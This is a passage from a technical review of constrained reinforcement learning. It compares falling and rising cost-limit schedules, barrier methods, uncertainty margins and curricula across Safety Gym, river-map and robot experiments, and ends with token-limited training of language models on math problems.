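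All the schedules raised the final return on all three tasks. The ranges below cover the three tasks and compare each schedule with the same algorithm under a fixed limit.

| Schedule | Gain in return, PPO-Lagrangian | Gain in return, CPO |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 10% to 300% | 3% to 30% |
| Linear | 20% to 600% | 5% to 60% |
| Cosine | 20% to 400% | 10% to 40% |
| Adaptive | 40% to 900% | 15% to 80% |

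The largest percentage gains probably reflect a very low starting point. A 900 percent gain means ten times the return, which is easiest to achieve when the fixed-limit agent earns almost nothing. Ray and colleagues had already found that multiplier methods give up most of the available reward on this benchmark. CPO's gains may be smaller because it often breaks the limit anyway, so a fixed limit reduces its return less.

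The extra cost during training was highest for the cosine schedule and lowest for the exponential one, matching the order of their average limits in the first table. The adaptive schedule had about the same cost as the linear one and the highest return on every task.

Final safety depended on the algorithm. PPO-Lagrangian met the deployment limit with every tightening schedule and also with a fixed limit. CPO often exceeded it in both cases, by similar amounts. In these experiments, gradual tightening increased reward substantially but made no visible difference to whether the final policy was safe. The evidence is cost curves averaged over five seeds, with standard-error bands, so it can't rule out that an occasional PPO-Lagrangian run ended over the limit.

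### Two river maps

The river example from the same paper shows that preset schedules can also make the final policy unsafe. On the map without a dry route, CPO and PPO-Lagrangian stayed on the starting tile under the fixed limit but crossed the river under each of the three preset schedules.

The map with a dry route has a limit of one river tile. Both algorithms found the dry route under the fixed limit, but all six combinations of algorithm and preset schedule ended over the limit. With the adaptive schedule, both algorithms also found the dry route. Shperberg and colleagues don't say how many seeds they used for the maps, so these results show that the failure can happen but not how often it does.

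They attribute the failure to convergence on a bad policy and suspect that trust-region methods are especially prone to it. They don't test this explanation, so it remains an inference.

A split feasible set would explain why the agent never found the dry route. As in the two-valley problem, the loose stage might have left the policy in a region that no path of safe policies connects to the one containing that route. But this doesn't explain why the agent broke the limit. An agent that stands still presumably enters no water, and both algorithms learned to stand still on the other map. The agent chooses among separate moves and can randomize, so it could have set off less and less often, steadily reducing its expected cost to zero. The resulting policy would have been poor but safe, yet the agents didn't learn it.

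Lost exploration explains the results better. By the time the limit becomes strict, the agent has spent most of its training learning to walk through the river and may almost never do anything else. Both algorithms learn to reduce cost by comparing sampled episodes, so they learn little when nearly every episode follows the same route and has the same cost. Suppose the detour takes ten particular moves and the trained policy gives each a probability of 10 percent. The agent would then complete the detour about once in ten billion episodes, whereas an untrained agent choosing evenly among three moves would complete it about once in 59,000. Training under the strict limit from the start works on this map because the agent learns that water is costly while it still moves almost at random.

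The adaptive schedule's success also suggests this, since that schedule adds noise when a policy has settled above its limit. But unlike the preset schedules, it waits for each stage to converge, and Shperberg and colleagues didn't run it without the noise. Adding the same noise to a linear schedule would be an easy test.

If this explanation is right, a slower preset schedule wouldn't help and might do harm by giving the policy more time to converge on the unsafe route. Engineers would need to keep the policy exploring until the limit reaches its target.

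### Budgets that adapt to the learner

In *Adversarial Constrained Policy Optimization*, Ma, Ji and Gao (2024) generate the sequence of limits during training. Their algorithm alternates between maximizing reward under the current cost budget and minimizing cost while keeping the reward it has just achieved. The resulting cost becomes the next budget. For example, if a robot reaches a reward of 20 under a budget of 60, then earns the same reward at a cost of 45, its next budget is 45.

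This can stop before the budget reaches the target. The algorithm then sets a new budget a fixed proportion of the way from the old one to the target, looks for the nearest policy that meets it, and resumes from there. If the learner has instead settled far below the target, the algorithm raises the budget, so the schedule can loosen as well as tighten.

The theory establishes little about the final policy. Ma and colleagues bound how much cost can rise from one round to the next by summing CPO's error bound over every update in the round, but CPO's bound was already too loose to be useful for a single update. They leave a guarantee for the step toward the target to future work.

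Their most useful experiment for judging schedules is a side comparison on a simulated Go1, a four-legged robot that has to follow speed commands. They ran one algorithm, interior-point policy optimization (IPO), both with a fixed limit and with a limit that fell gradually to the same value. IPO adds a penalty that grows without bound as cost approaches the limit. The task has eight kinds of cost, each with a limit of 2, and five of them stayed near zero. The table shows averages over five runs.

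| | IPO, falling limit | IPO, fixed limit | Ma and colleagues' full method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 0.86 ± 0.03 | 0.85 ± 0.03 | 0.93 ± 0.02 |
| Cost of abrupt changes in action | 1.52 | 0.94 | 1.44 |
| Cost of rolling and pitching | 1.63 | 1.47 | 1.69 |
| Cost of vertical movement | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.86 |

All three versions met every limit. The falling limit earned 0.01 more reward than the fixed one, well within the spread between runs, and its policies used much more of their allowance for abrupt actions. Ma and colleagues report that the falling limit's reward was high while the limit was loose but dropped as it tightened, so its early advantage did not last.

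This falls far short of the gains in Safety Gym, probably in part because the fixed limit did little harm here. The fixed-limit policy earned about nine-tenths as much as the best method, so it can't have been stuck as the river agents were.

Ma and colleagues cite more favorable evidence for planned budgets, a 2022 workshop paper on self-paced policy optimization with safety constraints that found higher rewards with a changing budget than with a fixed one. They object that someone who knows the task has to plan the sequence of budgets in advance. Results for budget schedules are therefore mixed, and schedules seem to help when a strict limit would stop the agent from exploring.

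Ma and colleagues compared their full method with several fixed-limit algorithms on four navigation tasks with a limit of 25. Of these, IPO is the closest comparison because their method uses it to solve each stage.

| Task | Reward, adaptive budget | Reward, fixed limit | Cost, adaptive budget | Cost, fixed limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car, drive to goal | 26.50 | 25.52 | 26.90 | 27.51 |
| Point robot, move to goal | 22.41 | 20.80 | 26.72 | 27.88 |
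| Car, drive in a circle | 14.01 | 13.94 | 24.30 | 26.75 |
| Point robot, move in a circle | 27.08 | 31.51 | 1.12 | 6.24 |

The adaptive budget lowered the average cost on all four tasks, but the car's circle task was the only one where this brought a violating policy within the limit. Besides its schedule, the method differs from IPO in that half of its training directly minimizes cost.

The final cost exceeded the limit on both goal tasks, but Ma and colleagues present these as good results because they judge cost by how close it is to the limit. By that measure, the final cost of 26.90 on the car's goal task is better than PPO-Lagrangian's 21.02, even though PPO-Lagrangian was the only one of the five methods to meet the limit on that task. No method met the limit on the point robot's goal task. The final cost there was 26.72, and CPO came slightly closer to the limit at 26.43, a difference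 Ma and colleagues call negligible.

Distance from the budget is a reasonable measure of how fully a policy uses its allowance, but a bad measure of safety, because it treats a cost above the budget the same as one equally far below it. The small spread makes matters worse here. The car's cost was 26.90 ± 0.14, and if that figure is the standard deviation across the five runs, no run can have been more than about 0.25 below the average, so all five would have ended above 26.6. On this task, the method consistently produces a policy that breaks the limit by 7 or 8 percent.

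### Taking the schedule out of a larger method

An ablation removes one part of a method and keeps the rest, so it can isolate the effect of a tightening schedule that its designers combined with other changes.

Zhang and Guo (2025), in *Safety Modulation*, multiply each reward by a weight that depends on the episode's predicted total cost, which is the cost so far plus a learned estimate of the cost still to come. With a limit of 25, the weight is close to 1 for most of the range, then falls to 0.67 at a predicted cost of 24, zero at 25, −2 at 26 and −8 at 27. Early in training the estimate is poor, and an error of two units can turn a reward into a heavy penalty. Zhang and Guo therefore start the limit at 50 and lower it linearly to 25 over the first 50 epochs. These epochs take up 1.5 million of the 10 million training steps, so the limit stays at 25 for the remaining 8.5 million, far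 longer than the final limit is held in the experiments of Shperberg and colleagues.

Without the schedule, the agent earned much less reward early in training on the easier of two goal tasks. On the harder task it earned significantly less reward, and its results varied more between runs. Zhang and Guo averaged only three runs, so a single run that never learned the harder task could account for much of the difference there. They report that removing parts of their method mainly affected reward, so the ablation gives no evidence that the schedule changed final safety. Average costs finished very close to 25, which they count as keeping to the limit.

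*Efficient Exploration Using Extra Safety Budget in Constrained Policy Optimization* keeps the limit at 25 or whatever the task requires, but adjusts CPO's prediction of the new policy's cost. It lowers the prediction if the update makes the agent avoid actions in states where the episode has already used up its allowance, and raises it if the update leads the agent further into danger. The constraint therefore loosens mainly for policies that are becoming safer.

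The size of this adjustment is proportional to α/(1 − α), where α falls from nearly 1 to 0 during training. The factor is 9 at α = 0.9, 1 at α = 0.5, and about 0.11 at α = 0.1. In the experiments, the extra budget started much larger than the cost limit and ended close to zero.

Without the extra budget, the method is plain CPO, so the comparison between them is fairly direct. On two tasks, a drone flying in a circle and a car pushing a box, the full method earned a much higher return than CPO at a slightly higher cost. The method deliberately permits more cost early in training, so higher costs over a whole run don't prove that the final policy was less safe. Across the four tasks in the main comparison, final costs were within the limit or very near it, averaged over what the paper calls several seeds. One of these tasks, in which a four-legged robot heads for a goal, provides almost no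 evidence about safety because its limit was about the cost that an unconstrained agent incurs.

Training under a loose limit first can also give the agent examples to copy. In *Imitate the Good and Avoid the Bad*, Hoang, Mai and Varakantham (2023) train a starting policy with PPO-Lagrangian under a limit of 28, then cut the limit to 18 in a single step. Their method then labels episodes as good if they have a high reward and a cost of at most 18, and as bad if they have a low reward or a cost above 18. The policy learns to produce more episodes like the good ones and fewer like the bad ones. A policy with an average cost of 28 will usually produce some episodes with a cost below 18, and because it trained under a looser limit, these tend to include some with a high reward.

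For a simplified version, Hoang and colleagues prove that a policy is feasible if none of its episodes exceeds the limit. This follows almost immediately, because if every episode's cost is at most 18, the average is too. Such a policy would also satisfy a limit on each individual episode, but it may not exist if outcomes depend partly on chance.

Hoang and colleagues' method earned the highest reward of all the constrained methods on six Safety Gym tasks while remaining safe on average, with six seeds per task. They attribute part of this result to the looser starting limit, but they don't compare it with starting at a limit of 18, so its contribution is unknown. The method also depends on the starting policy producing enough good episodes. In a test with six low-quality starting policies, one run failed to reach a high reward until Hoang and colleagues let the reward threshold for a good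 episode adapt to the learner.

### Raising a penalty instead of lowering a limit

Engineers can also tighten a constraint by increasing the penalty for violations. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning for Complex Reward Functions* (Freitag, Ceder and colleagues, 2024) does this in two stages. The agent first learns the task with no penalty. The full penalty applies once the policy has scored well for 20,000 steps by the learner's own estimate of future reward.

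One experiment used 15 simulated control tasks with a penalty on large actions, and four seeds, to compare agents that faced the full penalty from the start with agents trained in two stages, which faced it only later. With a small penalty, two-stage training made little difference. With a large one, agents that faced the full penalty from the start often learned to minimize it and ignored the task, while two-stage agents usually learned both to limit the penalty and to do the task.

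When Freitag and colleagues reset the network's weights at the switch to the strict stage, performance dropped sharply, but discarding the stored experience made little difference. The benefit of the loose stage therefore comes from the trained network, which can already do the task. This is consistent with the results on both river maps, because behavior learned in the loose stage carries over into the strict stage and helps only if a safe policy can use it.

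At the largest penalty, 7 of the 60 runs never switched automatically to the second stage, so their agents never trained on the penalty. Most of these runs hadn't learned the basic task. In a safety application, engineers would have to discard such policies however well they scored, because the schedule never reached its target.

Freitag and colleagues also trained a simulated mobile robot to reach a goal while keeping a steady speed, moving smoothly and staying near a planned path. Robots trained with the two-stage curriculum reached the goal more often than those trained without it, and scored about the same on the constraints. None of these experiments set a cost limit, so the final policies had no limit to pass or fail. The robot's reward also didn't include a penalty for collisions, because preliminary tests had suggested that such a penalty mainly hindered exploration.

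Other researchers have had less consistent success with changing rewards. According to Freitag and colleagues, Leyendecker and colleagues succeeded in robot assembly by raising constraint weights as the robot improved, but Pathare and colleagues found a three-stage version largely ineffective.

Rising penalties have another weakness. Behavior can change all at once when the penalty reaches a critical weight, as the two-route example showed for optimal policies. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Milosevic, Franz and colleagues, 2026) reports a result that looks like this in practice. In its method, each violation of size *c* multiplies the value of all later reward by e<sup>−λ*c*</sup>, where λ sets the strength of the penalty. At λ = 0.2, later reward counts for 14 percent of its normal value after ten violations of size 1, and for less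 than 1 percent after 25.

In one experiment, simulated humans learned to walk while λ rose from 0 to 0.2 over the first 5 million of 100 million training steps. A simpler version of the task, with a constraint only on walking speed, was also run without this gradual rise, using fixed values from 0.05 to 1. On this simpler task, the changes mainly affected early training, and the final policies behaved similarly.

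The results were much worse on a Safety Gymnasium task in which a car has to press buttons among hazards. With the penalty λ fixed within each run, the agent either exceeded the cost limit or lost most of its reward. This suggests that raising λ causes an abrupt change from an unsafe policy to one that is safe mostly because it does very little. The evidence about schedules is only indirect, because Milosevic and colleagues varied λ between runs and not during a run, and a value they didn't try might have worked. But if the change is abrupt, raising λ slowly during training would still take the learner straight from one kind of policy to the other.

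The form of the penalty may add to the problem, because after many violations an agent's future reward is worth almost nothing and one more violation hardly matters. Milosevic and colleagues prove that the quantity their method controls can stay the same while expected cost grows without bound. Lowering a cost limit avoids that mismatch because it acts directly on expected cost.

On a goal task, one version of the method had an average cost of 23.3 after 3 million steps, below the limit of 25. The spread was 11.4, so some runs probably ended well above the limit.

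The table lists the comparisons. "Met" means that average final cost was within the limit.

| Experiment | Seeds | Final limit met with tightening? | Final limit met without it? | Change in return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shperberg and colleagues, PPO-Lagrangian | 5 | Yes | Yes | +10% to +900% |
| Shperberg and colleagues, CPO | 5 | Often not | Often not | +3% to +80% |
| River map without a dry route, preset schedules | Not given | Yes | Yes, by standing still | From never reaching the goal to reaching it |
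| River map with a dry route, preset schedules | Not given | No | Yes | Not given |
| River map with a dry route, adaptive schedule | Not given | Yes | Yes | None; both found the best route |
| Ma and colleagues, quadruped, falling limit | 5 | Yes | Yes | +1%, within the spread |
| Ma and colleagues, full method against IPO | 5 | On 2 of 4 tasks | On 1 of 4 tasks | −14% to +8% |
| Zhang and Guo | 3 | Approximately | No clear difference | Higher on the harder task; higher early on the easier one |
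| *Efficient Exploration Using Extra Safety Budget in Constrained Policy Optimization* | Several | Met or very close | Costs slightly lower | Much higher on two tasks |
| Hoang and colleagues | 6 | Yes | Not tested | Not isolated |
| Freitag and colleagues | 4 | No limit applied | No limit applied | Higher when the penalty was large |
| Milosevic and colleagues, gradual rise in penalty | 3 | No cost limit applied | No cost limit applied | Little lasting change |

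## Experiments and proofs that approach the limit from the safe side

A schedule can also start below the target limit and rise to it. The wheeled robot's limit might start at 10 and rise to 25. Raising the limit never makes a feasible policy infeasible, so engineers can return to an earlier policy that already meets the target if training goes wrong halfway. If the limit falls instead, they may have no such policy until the end of training.

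The lag in the Lagrange multiplier also becomes less dangerous. In the earlier calculation, the multiplier had to rise by 2 over 500 updates, which kept the policy's cost about 4 units over the falling limit. If the limit rises instead and the multiplier has to fall by 2 over 500 updates, the same formula puts the cost about 4 units under the limit. When the limit reaches its target of 25, the policy's cost is then about 21, which loses some reward but is safe.

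### A rising budget

Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration*, combine a rising limit with a change to what the policy takes as input. Their method, Simmer, adds a number *z* to the state that records how much of the episode's cost budget remains:

$$z_{k+1}=\frac{z_k-c_k}{\gamma_c},\qquad z_0=d .$$

Here γ<sub>c</sub> is the discount factor for cost. If it equals 1, each step simply subtracts its cost from the budget.

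The paper illustrates the need for this input with two routes that cross on the way to a goal. Each route stays within the limit, but switching from one to the other at the crossing exceeds it. A policy without *z* can't account for the cost the robot has already incurred when it reaches the crossing. *Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty* (2021) uses a similar counter and notes the drawback that the agent has to learn what is safe for every possible remaining budget.

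The counter also suits a rising schedule. If costs aren't discounted, a robot that has used 15 units of a budget of 25 has the same options as a robot at the same spot with 10 units left from a smaller budget. So what a robot learns under a limit of 10 still applies under a limit of 25.

Sootla and colleagues start with a strict budget because they observed that lower budgets usually led to smaller bursts of cost during training. They suspect that the policy quickly learns which actions are extremely unsafe. They also assume that the agent can solve the task at every budget in the schedule.

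Simmer has two automatic ways to set the budget. One is a proportional-integral (PI) controller, a standard device in control engineering. It subtracts the measured cost from a planned reference budget to get an error *e*<sub>*k*</sub>, then changes the budget by

$$u_k=K_p\,e_k+K_i\sum_{i\le k}e_i ,$$

up to a maximum step in either direction. The constants *K*<sub>p</sub> and *K*<sub>i</sub> set how strongly it reacts to the latest error and to the sum of recent errors. The budget tends to rise when the policy costs less than planned and to fall when it costs more.

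The alternative uses Q-learning, which estimates the value of each choice from experience. It picks one of three moves after each round of training and receives these rewards:

| Measured cost | Lower the budget | Keep it | Raise it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well over the budget | 2 | −1 | −1 |
| Close to the budget | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Well under the budget | −1 | 1 | 2 |

Sootla and colleagues tested both versions, one with a PI controller and one with Q-learning, on a simulated pendulum that had to swing upright while every episode stayed within budget. Both reduced the number of episodes that broke the limit during training, compared with the same algorithm without a schedule, but neither prevented an initial burst of violations. The PI controller did better than Q-learning, but engineers have to plan its reference schedule.

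When the limit applied to average cost, much of the improvement came from the extra input, *z*. On the pendulum, adding *z* to an ordinary multiplier method almost eliminated violations, and Sootla and colleagues concluded that the automatic schedules were unnecessary there. On another task, with a large hazard in front of the goal, they raised the limit from 1 to 5, 10, 15 and then 20 at equal intervals. Training was fairly stable even without *z*, so the rising limit seems to help by itself, though they ran each setting only three times.

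The largest test compared Simmer with PID-Lagrangian, whose multiplier also responds to the current excess cost and how fast it is changing. It covered six Safety Gym tasks with five seeds each, and the limit rose from 10 to 25 in steps of 5. Simmer earned about the same return and generally had lower costs, both during training and in the final policy. But this version of Simmer added both the schedule and the extra input, so the result doesn't show how much the rising limit contributed.

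With or without Simmer, some seeds on one pushing task ended with a return of about 15 and others with about 5. Sootla and colleagues attribute this to local maxima. They also acknowledge that Simmer needs more training data because it learns a series of safe policies, and that it has no provable safety guarantee.

### Barriers that weaken during training

A barrier method keeps the limit fixed but penalizes the policy for getting close to it. Interior-point policy optimization, which Ma and colleagues used inside their adaptive budget method, comes from Liu, Ding and Liu (2019), in *IPO*. In simplified form, it maximizes

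$$J_r(\pi)+\frac{1}{t}\,\log\big(d-J_c(\pi)\big).$$

A larger *t* weakens the penalty everywhere except very close to the limit.

In the two-route example, the best policy under this barrier has a cost of *d* − 1.25/*t*. At a limit of 1, that gives:

| *t* | Cost of the best policy | Return | Loss compared with the best safe return of 6.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.375 | 6.30 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.875 | 6.70 | 0.10 |
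| 100 | 0.9875 | 6.79 | 0.01 |

The loss here is exactly 1/*t*. Liu and colleagues derive a general bound of *m*/*t* for *m* limits. In their proof, the barrier has the same effect at the solution as a Lagrange multiplier of 1/(*t*(*d* − *J*<sub>c</sub>)). Multiplying this by the unused allowance, *d* − *J*<sub>c</sub>, gives 1/*t* for each limit.

The proof also assumes that any point where the gradient is zero is the global optimum, which holds for convex problems but not for neural networks in general. In the two-valley problem at a limit of 1, a barrier learner that starts near the bottom of the left valley approaches *x* = −0.45 as *t* grows, even though *x* = 1.18 is also within the limit. It stays safe but earns 1.63 less reward than it could, whereas the learner that followed a falling limit into the right-hand valley broke the target.

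Textbook barrier methods raise *t* in stages and start each stage from the previous solution. This is a continuation method, and its solutions follow a path, called the central path, that stays strictly inside the limit. For convex problems, *Parallel Optimization of Polynomials for Large-scale Problems in Stability and Control* (2017) gives the standard result that the solutions converge to the constrained optimum as *t* grows. The cost rises toward the limit along this path, as in the table, so raising *t* works much like raising a limit.

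Liu and colleagues keep *t* fixed during training and choose its value for each task by binary search, since a larger *t* gave higher reward and higher cost but slower convergence. Belouadah and colleagues note that a larger *t* also makes gradients steeper near the limit. The final stages of a rising schedule are therefore likely to be the hardest, because the policy is close to the limit and a small error can push it over. *Central Path Proximal Policy Optimization* (Milosevic, Müller and Scherf, 2025) modifies a standard training algorithm so that its policies stay near the central path, and reports better performance and tighter enforcement than comparable methods.

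A barrier method has to start from a policy within the limit, because the logarithm is undefined when the cost is over it. In one of Liu and colleagues' tasks, a robot collects apples and may pick up at most 0.1 bombs per run on average. An untrained policy picked up about 0.8, so something other than the barrier had to bring the policy within the limit.

Averaged over ten seeds, IPO earned more reward than CPO at a lower cost on the three robot tasks. With the bomb limit loosened to 1, CPO's cost rose to about 1, but IPO's fell to about 0.25. In later tests by Ma and colleagues, however, IPO with a fixed limit ended above that limit on three of four navigation tasks. A barrier based on estimated costs doesn't ensure that the real cost stays within the limit.

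In *A safe exploration approach to constrained Markov decision processes* (2023), Ni and Kamgarpour adapt an algorithm from *Log Barriers for Safe Black-box Optimization with Application to Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022). Training starts from a known policy strictly within the limit. At each update, the algorithm calculates confidence intervals for the cost and its gradient, then takes a step short enough to stay within the limit. They prove that, with high probability, every policy during training meets the limit on expected cost, and the last one is also close to optimal if the network is expressive enough.

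The proof requires that near the limit there is always a direction that lowers cost at some minimum rate. This is a stronger version of the condition Guddat and colleagues use to rule out broken paths. Another of the proof's assumptions fails for common softmax policies as their choices become nearly deterministic.

The guarantee also needs a lot of data. The number of episodes needed for an accurate gradient grows with the inverse fourth power of the distance to the limit, so halving the distance takes 16 times as many episodes. Reducing the reward error to a tenth of its value requires about a million times as many samples in total, compared with about 10,000 times as many for a leading method that guarantees only that violations average out to zero over training.

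### Margins that shrink with uncertainty

A learner that doesn't know how its environment works can keep a safety margin to account for its uncertainty. It calculates the highest cost that is still plausible given its data and keeps that below the limit. As it collects more data, this estimate gets closer to the true cost, so the learner can operate closer to the limit. The effect resembles raising the limit gradually, at a rate that depends on the data.

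Li, Shu and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, apply this idea to problems with finitely many states and several rewards. Their algorithm starts with a known safe policy whose cost is also known. When a new policy might break the limit, the algorithm tosses a weighted coin before each episode to decide whether to run the new policy or the safe one. For one cost limit *d*, a safe policy with cost *s* and a new policy with a plausible worst-case cost *u* above *d*, the probability of running the safe policy is

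$$\psi=\frac{u-d}{u-s}.$$

Suppose the limit is 25 and the safe policy averages 5. If the new policy could average as much as 45, the algorithm runs the safe one half the time, which keeps the worst-case overall average at 25. After more data lowers the new policy's worst case to 30, the algorithm runs the safe policy only one time in five.

Li and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ for a chosen failure probability δ, the returned policy and every policy run during training meet the limit on expected cost. The guarantee applies to the policy with the coin toss included, so in the example, an episode that runs the new policy may have an expected cost of 45.

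The returned policy is a single policy whose visit frequencies are the average of those of all the policies run, rather than the last policy from training. Because cost is linear in visit frequencies, averaging safe policies in this way gives a safe one. However, the formula for this average uses the true transition probabilities, which the learner can only estimate.

The starting policy also needs enough margin below the limit. One term in the bound on lost reward scales with the inverse square of this margin, so halving the margin quadruples the term. If engineers know a safe policy but not how far below the limit it stays, a modified version of the algorithm estimates the margin first and still guarantees zero violations. If they don't know a safe policy, the total violation during training is no longer zero, but it stays below a constant regardless of the number of episodes.

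*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* extends this approach to continuous states and actions. Its algorithm draws many possible models of how the system moves and accepts only policies that meet a stricter limit in all of them:

$$J_c(\pi,f^m)\le d-\Delta_\zeta ,\qquad \Delta_\zeta=\zeta\,\frac{\sqrt{n}\,T^2\,C_{\max}}{\sigma}.$$

Here *f*<sup>*m*</sup> is one sampled model, and ζ is how close at least one sample must be to the real system. The state has *n* variables, an episode has *T* steps, *C*<sub>max</sub> is the highest possible cost per step, and σ measures the random noise in the system. For the same ζ, doubling the episode length quadruples the margin.

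This margin stays fixed during training. The restrictions loosen because new data brings the sampled models closer together, so a policy no longer has to be safe in models that the data has ruled out.

With probability at least 1 − 2δ, the policy in every episode and the policy returned at the end have an expected cost of at most *d* on the real system. The proof assumes that the initial model's error has a known bound and that at least one policy is safe under every model within that bound. It also assumes that a Gaussian process, a statistical model that estimates its own uncertainty, describes the system.

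The reward guarantee covers only part of the feasible set. The returned policy is nearly as good as any policy that can be reached from one known to be safe at the start, along a continuous path of policies that are safe with some margin. The policies in this analysis are deterministic, so the connectedness result of Zeng and colleagues, which relies on mixing policies, doesn't apply. As with a barrier, a split in the feasible set may reduce the learner's reward but doesn't make the learner unsafe.

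In two simulated tasks with five seeds each, the algorithm stayed within the limit in every training episode. A version that checked only the average model broke the limit. The researchers also trained a real remote-controlled race car to drive around an obstacle, starting from recorded driving data. Over three seeds, the car improved on its starting policy and stayed within the limit throughout. It used an ensemble of neural networks instead of a Gaussian process, so the proof doesn't cover this result.

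### Easier tasks and temporary help

Engineers can also keep the limit fixed and make early training safer in other ways. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Curriculum Induction* (Turchetta, Kolobov and colleagues, 2020) adds an automatic teacher that intervenes when the learner is in danger. Each intervention has a set of trigger states and a simple controller that moves the learner to safety when it enters one of those states. The teacher doesn't need to be able to do the task.

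While the teacher is active, the student trains under two limits. Its expected number of accidents may be at most κ<sub>*i*</sub>, and its expected number of rescues at most τ<sub>*i*</sub>. If the deployment limit on accidents is κ, Turchetta and colleagues prove that

$$\kappa_i+\tau_i\le\kappa$$

is enough for any policy that meets both training limits to be safe without the teacher. This allows for the worst case, in which every episode with a rescue would otherwise have ended in an accident. If the deployment limit is one accident in 100 episodes, the student may need at most one rescue in 100 by the end of training. Engineers can measure the rescue rate before they remove the teacher.

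Safety during training separately requires that the student be unable to reach an unsafe state without first passing through a trigger state. Neither result guarantees that a neural network will learn a policy that needs few enough rescues.

The teacher learns which interventions to use, and in what order, by training one student after another. In two simulated environments, its students earned reward at least comparable to that of students trained without a curriculum, and were much safer during training. Even when the interventions couldn't prevent every accident, training was three orders of magnitude safer than with existing methods.

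*RBGA* (2026) gradually withdraws help from a robot hand that is learning to manipulate objects. A guide policy takes part in early training, and its share of each episode falls to zero on a schedule while the cost limit stays at 30. The method also accounts for the remaining budget when choosing between actions. Without this feature, training took longer to meet the limit and earned no more reward.

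Other curricula change the task itself. Koprulu, Simão and colleagues (2025), in *Safety-Prioritizing Curricula for Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, show how this can go wrong in a maze with hazards the agent must avoid. An ordinary curriculum moves the goal gradually toward its final position and ignores cost, so it places many of the early goals inside the hazard area. The agent then learns either to drive through hazards or to stay away from the goal.

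Their method chooses low-cost tasks first. Once the agent is safe on those, it favors tasks with a high reward, and then it moves toward the target tasks while giving safety and reward equal weight. Koprulu and colleagues measure safety by the constraint violation regret, which adds up the excess cost over all *L* training episodes:

$$\text{Regret}=\sum_{l=1}^{L}\max\big(0,\;J_c(\pi_l)-d\big).$$

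With a limit of 25, an episode whose policy has an expected cost of 40 adds 15 to the total, and one whose policy has an expected cost of 20 adds nothing, so safe episodes can't cancel unsafe ones. In experiments, the method reached optimal performance with less regret than the other curricula.

However, the regret depends on which tasks the curriculum chose. An agent practicing in an empty maze adds no regret, even if its policy would be dangerous around hazards. Low regret during training is therefore not evidence that the final policy is safe on the target task.

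In *Making Reinforcement Learning Safer via Curriculum Learning*, Toonen and Simão trained agents on a series of increasingly hazardous courses with a cost limit of 5. In the preset version, the course changed after 10, 20, 40, 100, 300 and 700 epochs of 1,000 steps each. In the adaptive version, the agent moved to the next course after enough epochs in which it completed the task with an expected cost of at most β times the limit. With β = 0.8, that meant a cost of 4 or less, which left some room for the next course to be harder. They report lower regret with little loss of task performance.

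The main safety advantage of a rising limit is that a policy that meets a limit of 10 also meets a limit of 25 on the same course. Changing the task doesn't offer this guarantee, because a policy with a cost of 3 on an easy course may have a cost of 30 on the next one.

### Choosing between a falling and a rising limit

| | Falling limit | Rising limit or shrinking margin |
|---|---|---|
| Needed at the start | Somewhere that extra violations are acceptable | A task the agent can solve under a stricter limit; barriers and proofs also need a known safe policy |
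| Main risk | The policy settles on behavior that the target forbids | The policy is too cautious and misses better safe behavior |
| Safety of the final policy in theory | No general guarantee for neural networks | High-probability guarantees under strong assumptions |
| Safety of the final policy in experiments | Depends on the algorithm; much the same as with a fixed limit in Safety Gym | Average costs generally a little lower with Simmer than with a fixed limit |

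The guarantees in the right-hand column come from careful cost estimates and a safe starting policy. Without these, an agent trained under a rising limit can still break the target if it discovers a more rewarding and more dangerous behavior late in training.

Researchers disagree about whether raising or lowering the cost limit makes early training more stable. Sootla and colleagues found smaller bursts of cost under lower budgets. But *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) reports that enforcing the target from the start causes sharp spikes in cost and swings in the Lagrange multiplier, so its method lowers the limit smoothly from the policy's current cost. Zhang and Guo also prefer lowering the limit, partly because an agent that settles on safe behavior too early may never explore enough to do the task well.

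Starting with a very strict limit can prevent learning. In *Reinforcement Learning in a Safety-Embedded MDP with Trajectory Optimization* (2023), multiplier methods on Safety Gym tasks failed to earn a reasonable reward when the cost limit was zero instead of the usual 25.

No study appears to have directly compared lowering a limit during training with raising one. A fair test would train one algorithm for the same number of steps with a limit that falls from 100 to 25, a limit that rises from 10 to 25, and a fixed limit of 25. The falling and rising limits would reach 25 at the same point in training, and researchers would report the final cost for every seed.

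Whether it helps to start with a strict limit and then loosen it probably depends on the task. On the river map without a dry route, crossing takes the full limit of five river tiles. A schedule that rises from two tiles to five makes crossing impossible until the last stage, which violates Simmer's assumption that the agent can solve the task at every budget. Agents trained at five tiles from the start already learned to stand still, so a stricter start would probably do no better. On the map with a dry route, the agent can reach the goal without entering the water, so a strict start leaves the task solvable and removes the incentive to wade.

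## Evidence from language models and large robot policies

The simulated robots in the earlier experiments mostly learned their task and their safety limit together. Language models and large robot policies can usually do the task before safety training starts, so a strict limit can destroy existing skills as well as prevent them from learning new ones.

### A token limit on every answer

Tzannetos, Kamalaruban and Singla, in *Curriculum Design for Trajectory-Constrained Agent*, train language models to solve math problems within a set number of tokens, the word fragments in which such models write. Their limit applies to each episode instead of to the average. An episode *ξ* earns its reward only if its total cost is within the limit α:

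$$J^{\alpha}(\xi)=R(\xi)\cdot\mathbf{1}\big[C(\xi)\le\alpha\big].$$

*R* is the episode's total reward and *C* is its total cost. The last factor equals 1 if the episode stays within the limit and 0 otherwise. For a math problem, *R* is 1 for a correct answer and *C* is the number of tokens.

This objective counts a success only if it stays within the limit, but it doesn't force the agent to keep to the limit. A wrong answer scores zero at any length, so the model loses nothing by running over the limit on a problem it will get wrong anyway. If the limit were on time spent in hazard zones, a robot with no chance of reaching its goal would have no reason to stay out of them.

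During training, each problem has its own limit. The method sets it as close to the target as possible while the current policy still succeeds on at least half of its recent attempts, usually the last ten. Suppose the target is 14 tokens and seven of the last ten answers were correct, with lengths of 30, 45, 60, 80, 95, 120 and 140 tokens. Five of the ten answers were correct and within 95 tokens, so 95 becomes the new limit. The limit falls as the model produces shorter solutions, and rises again if the model starts to fail.

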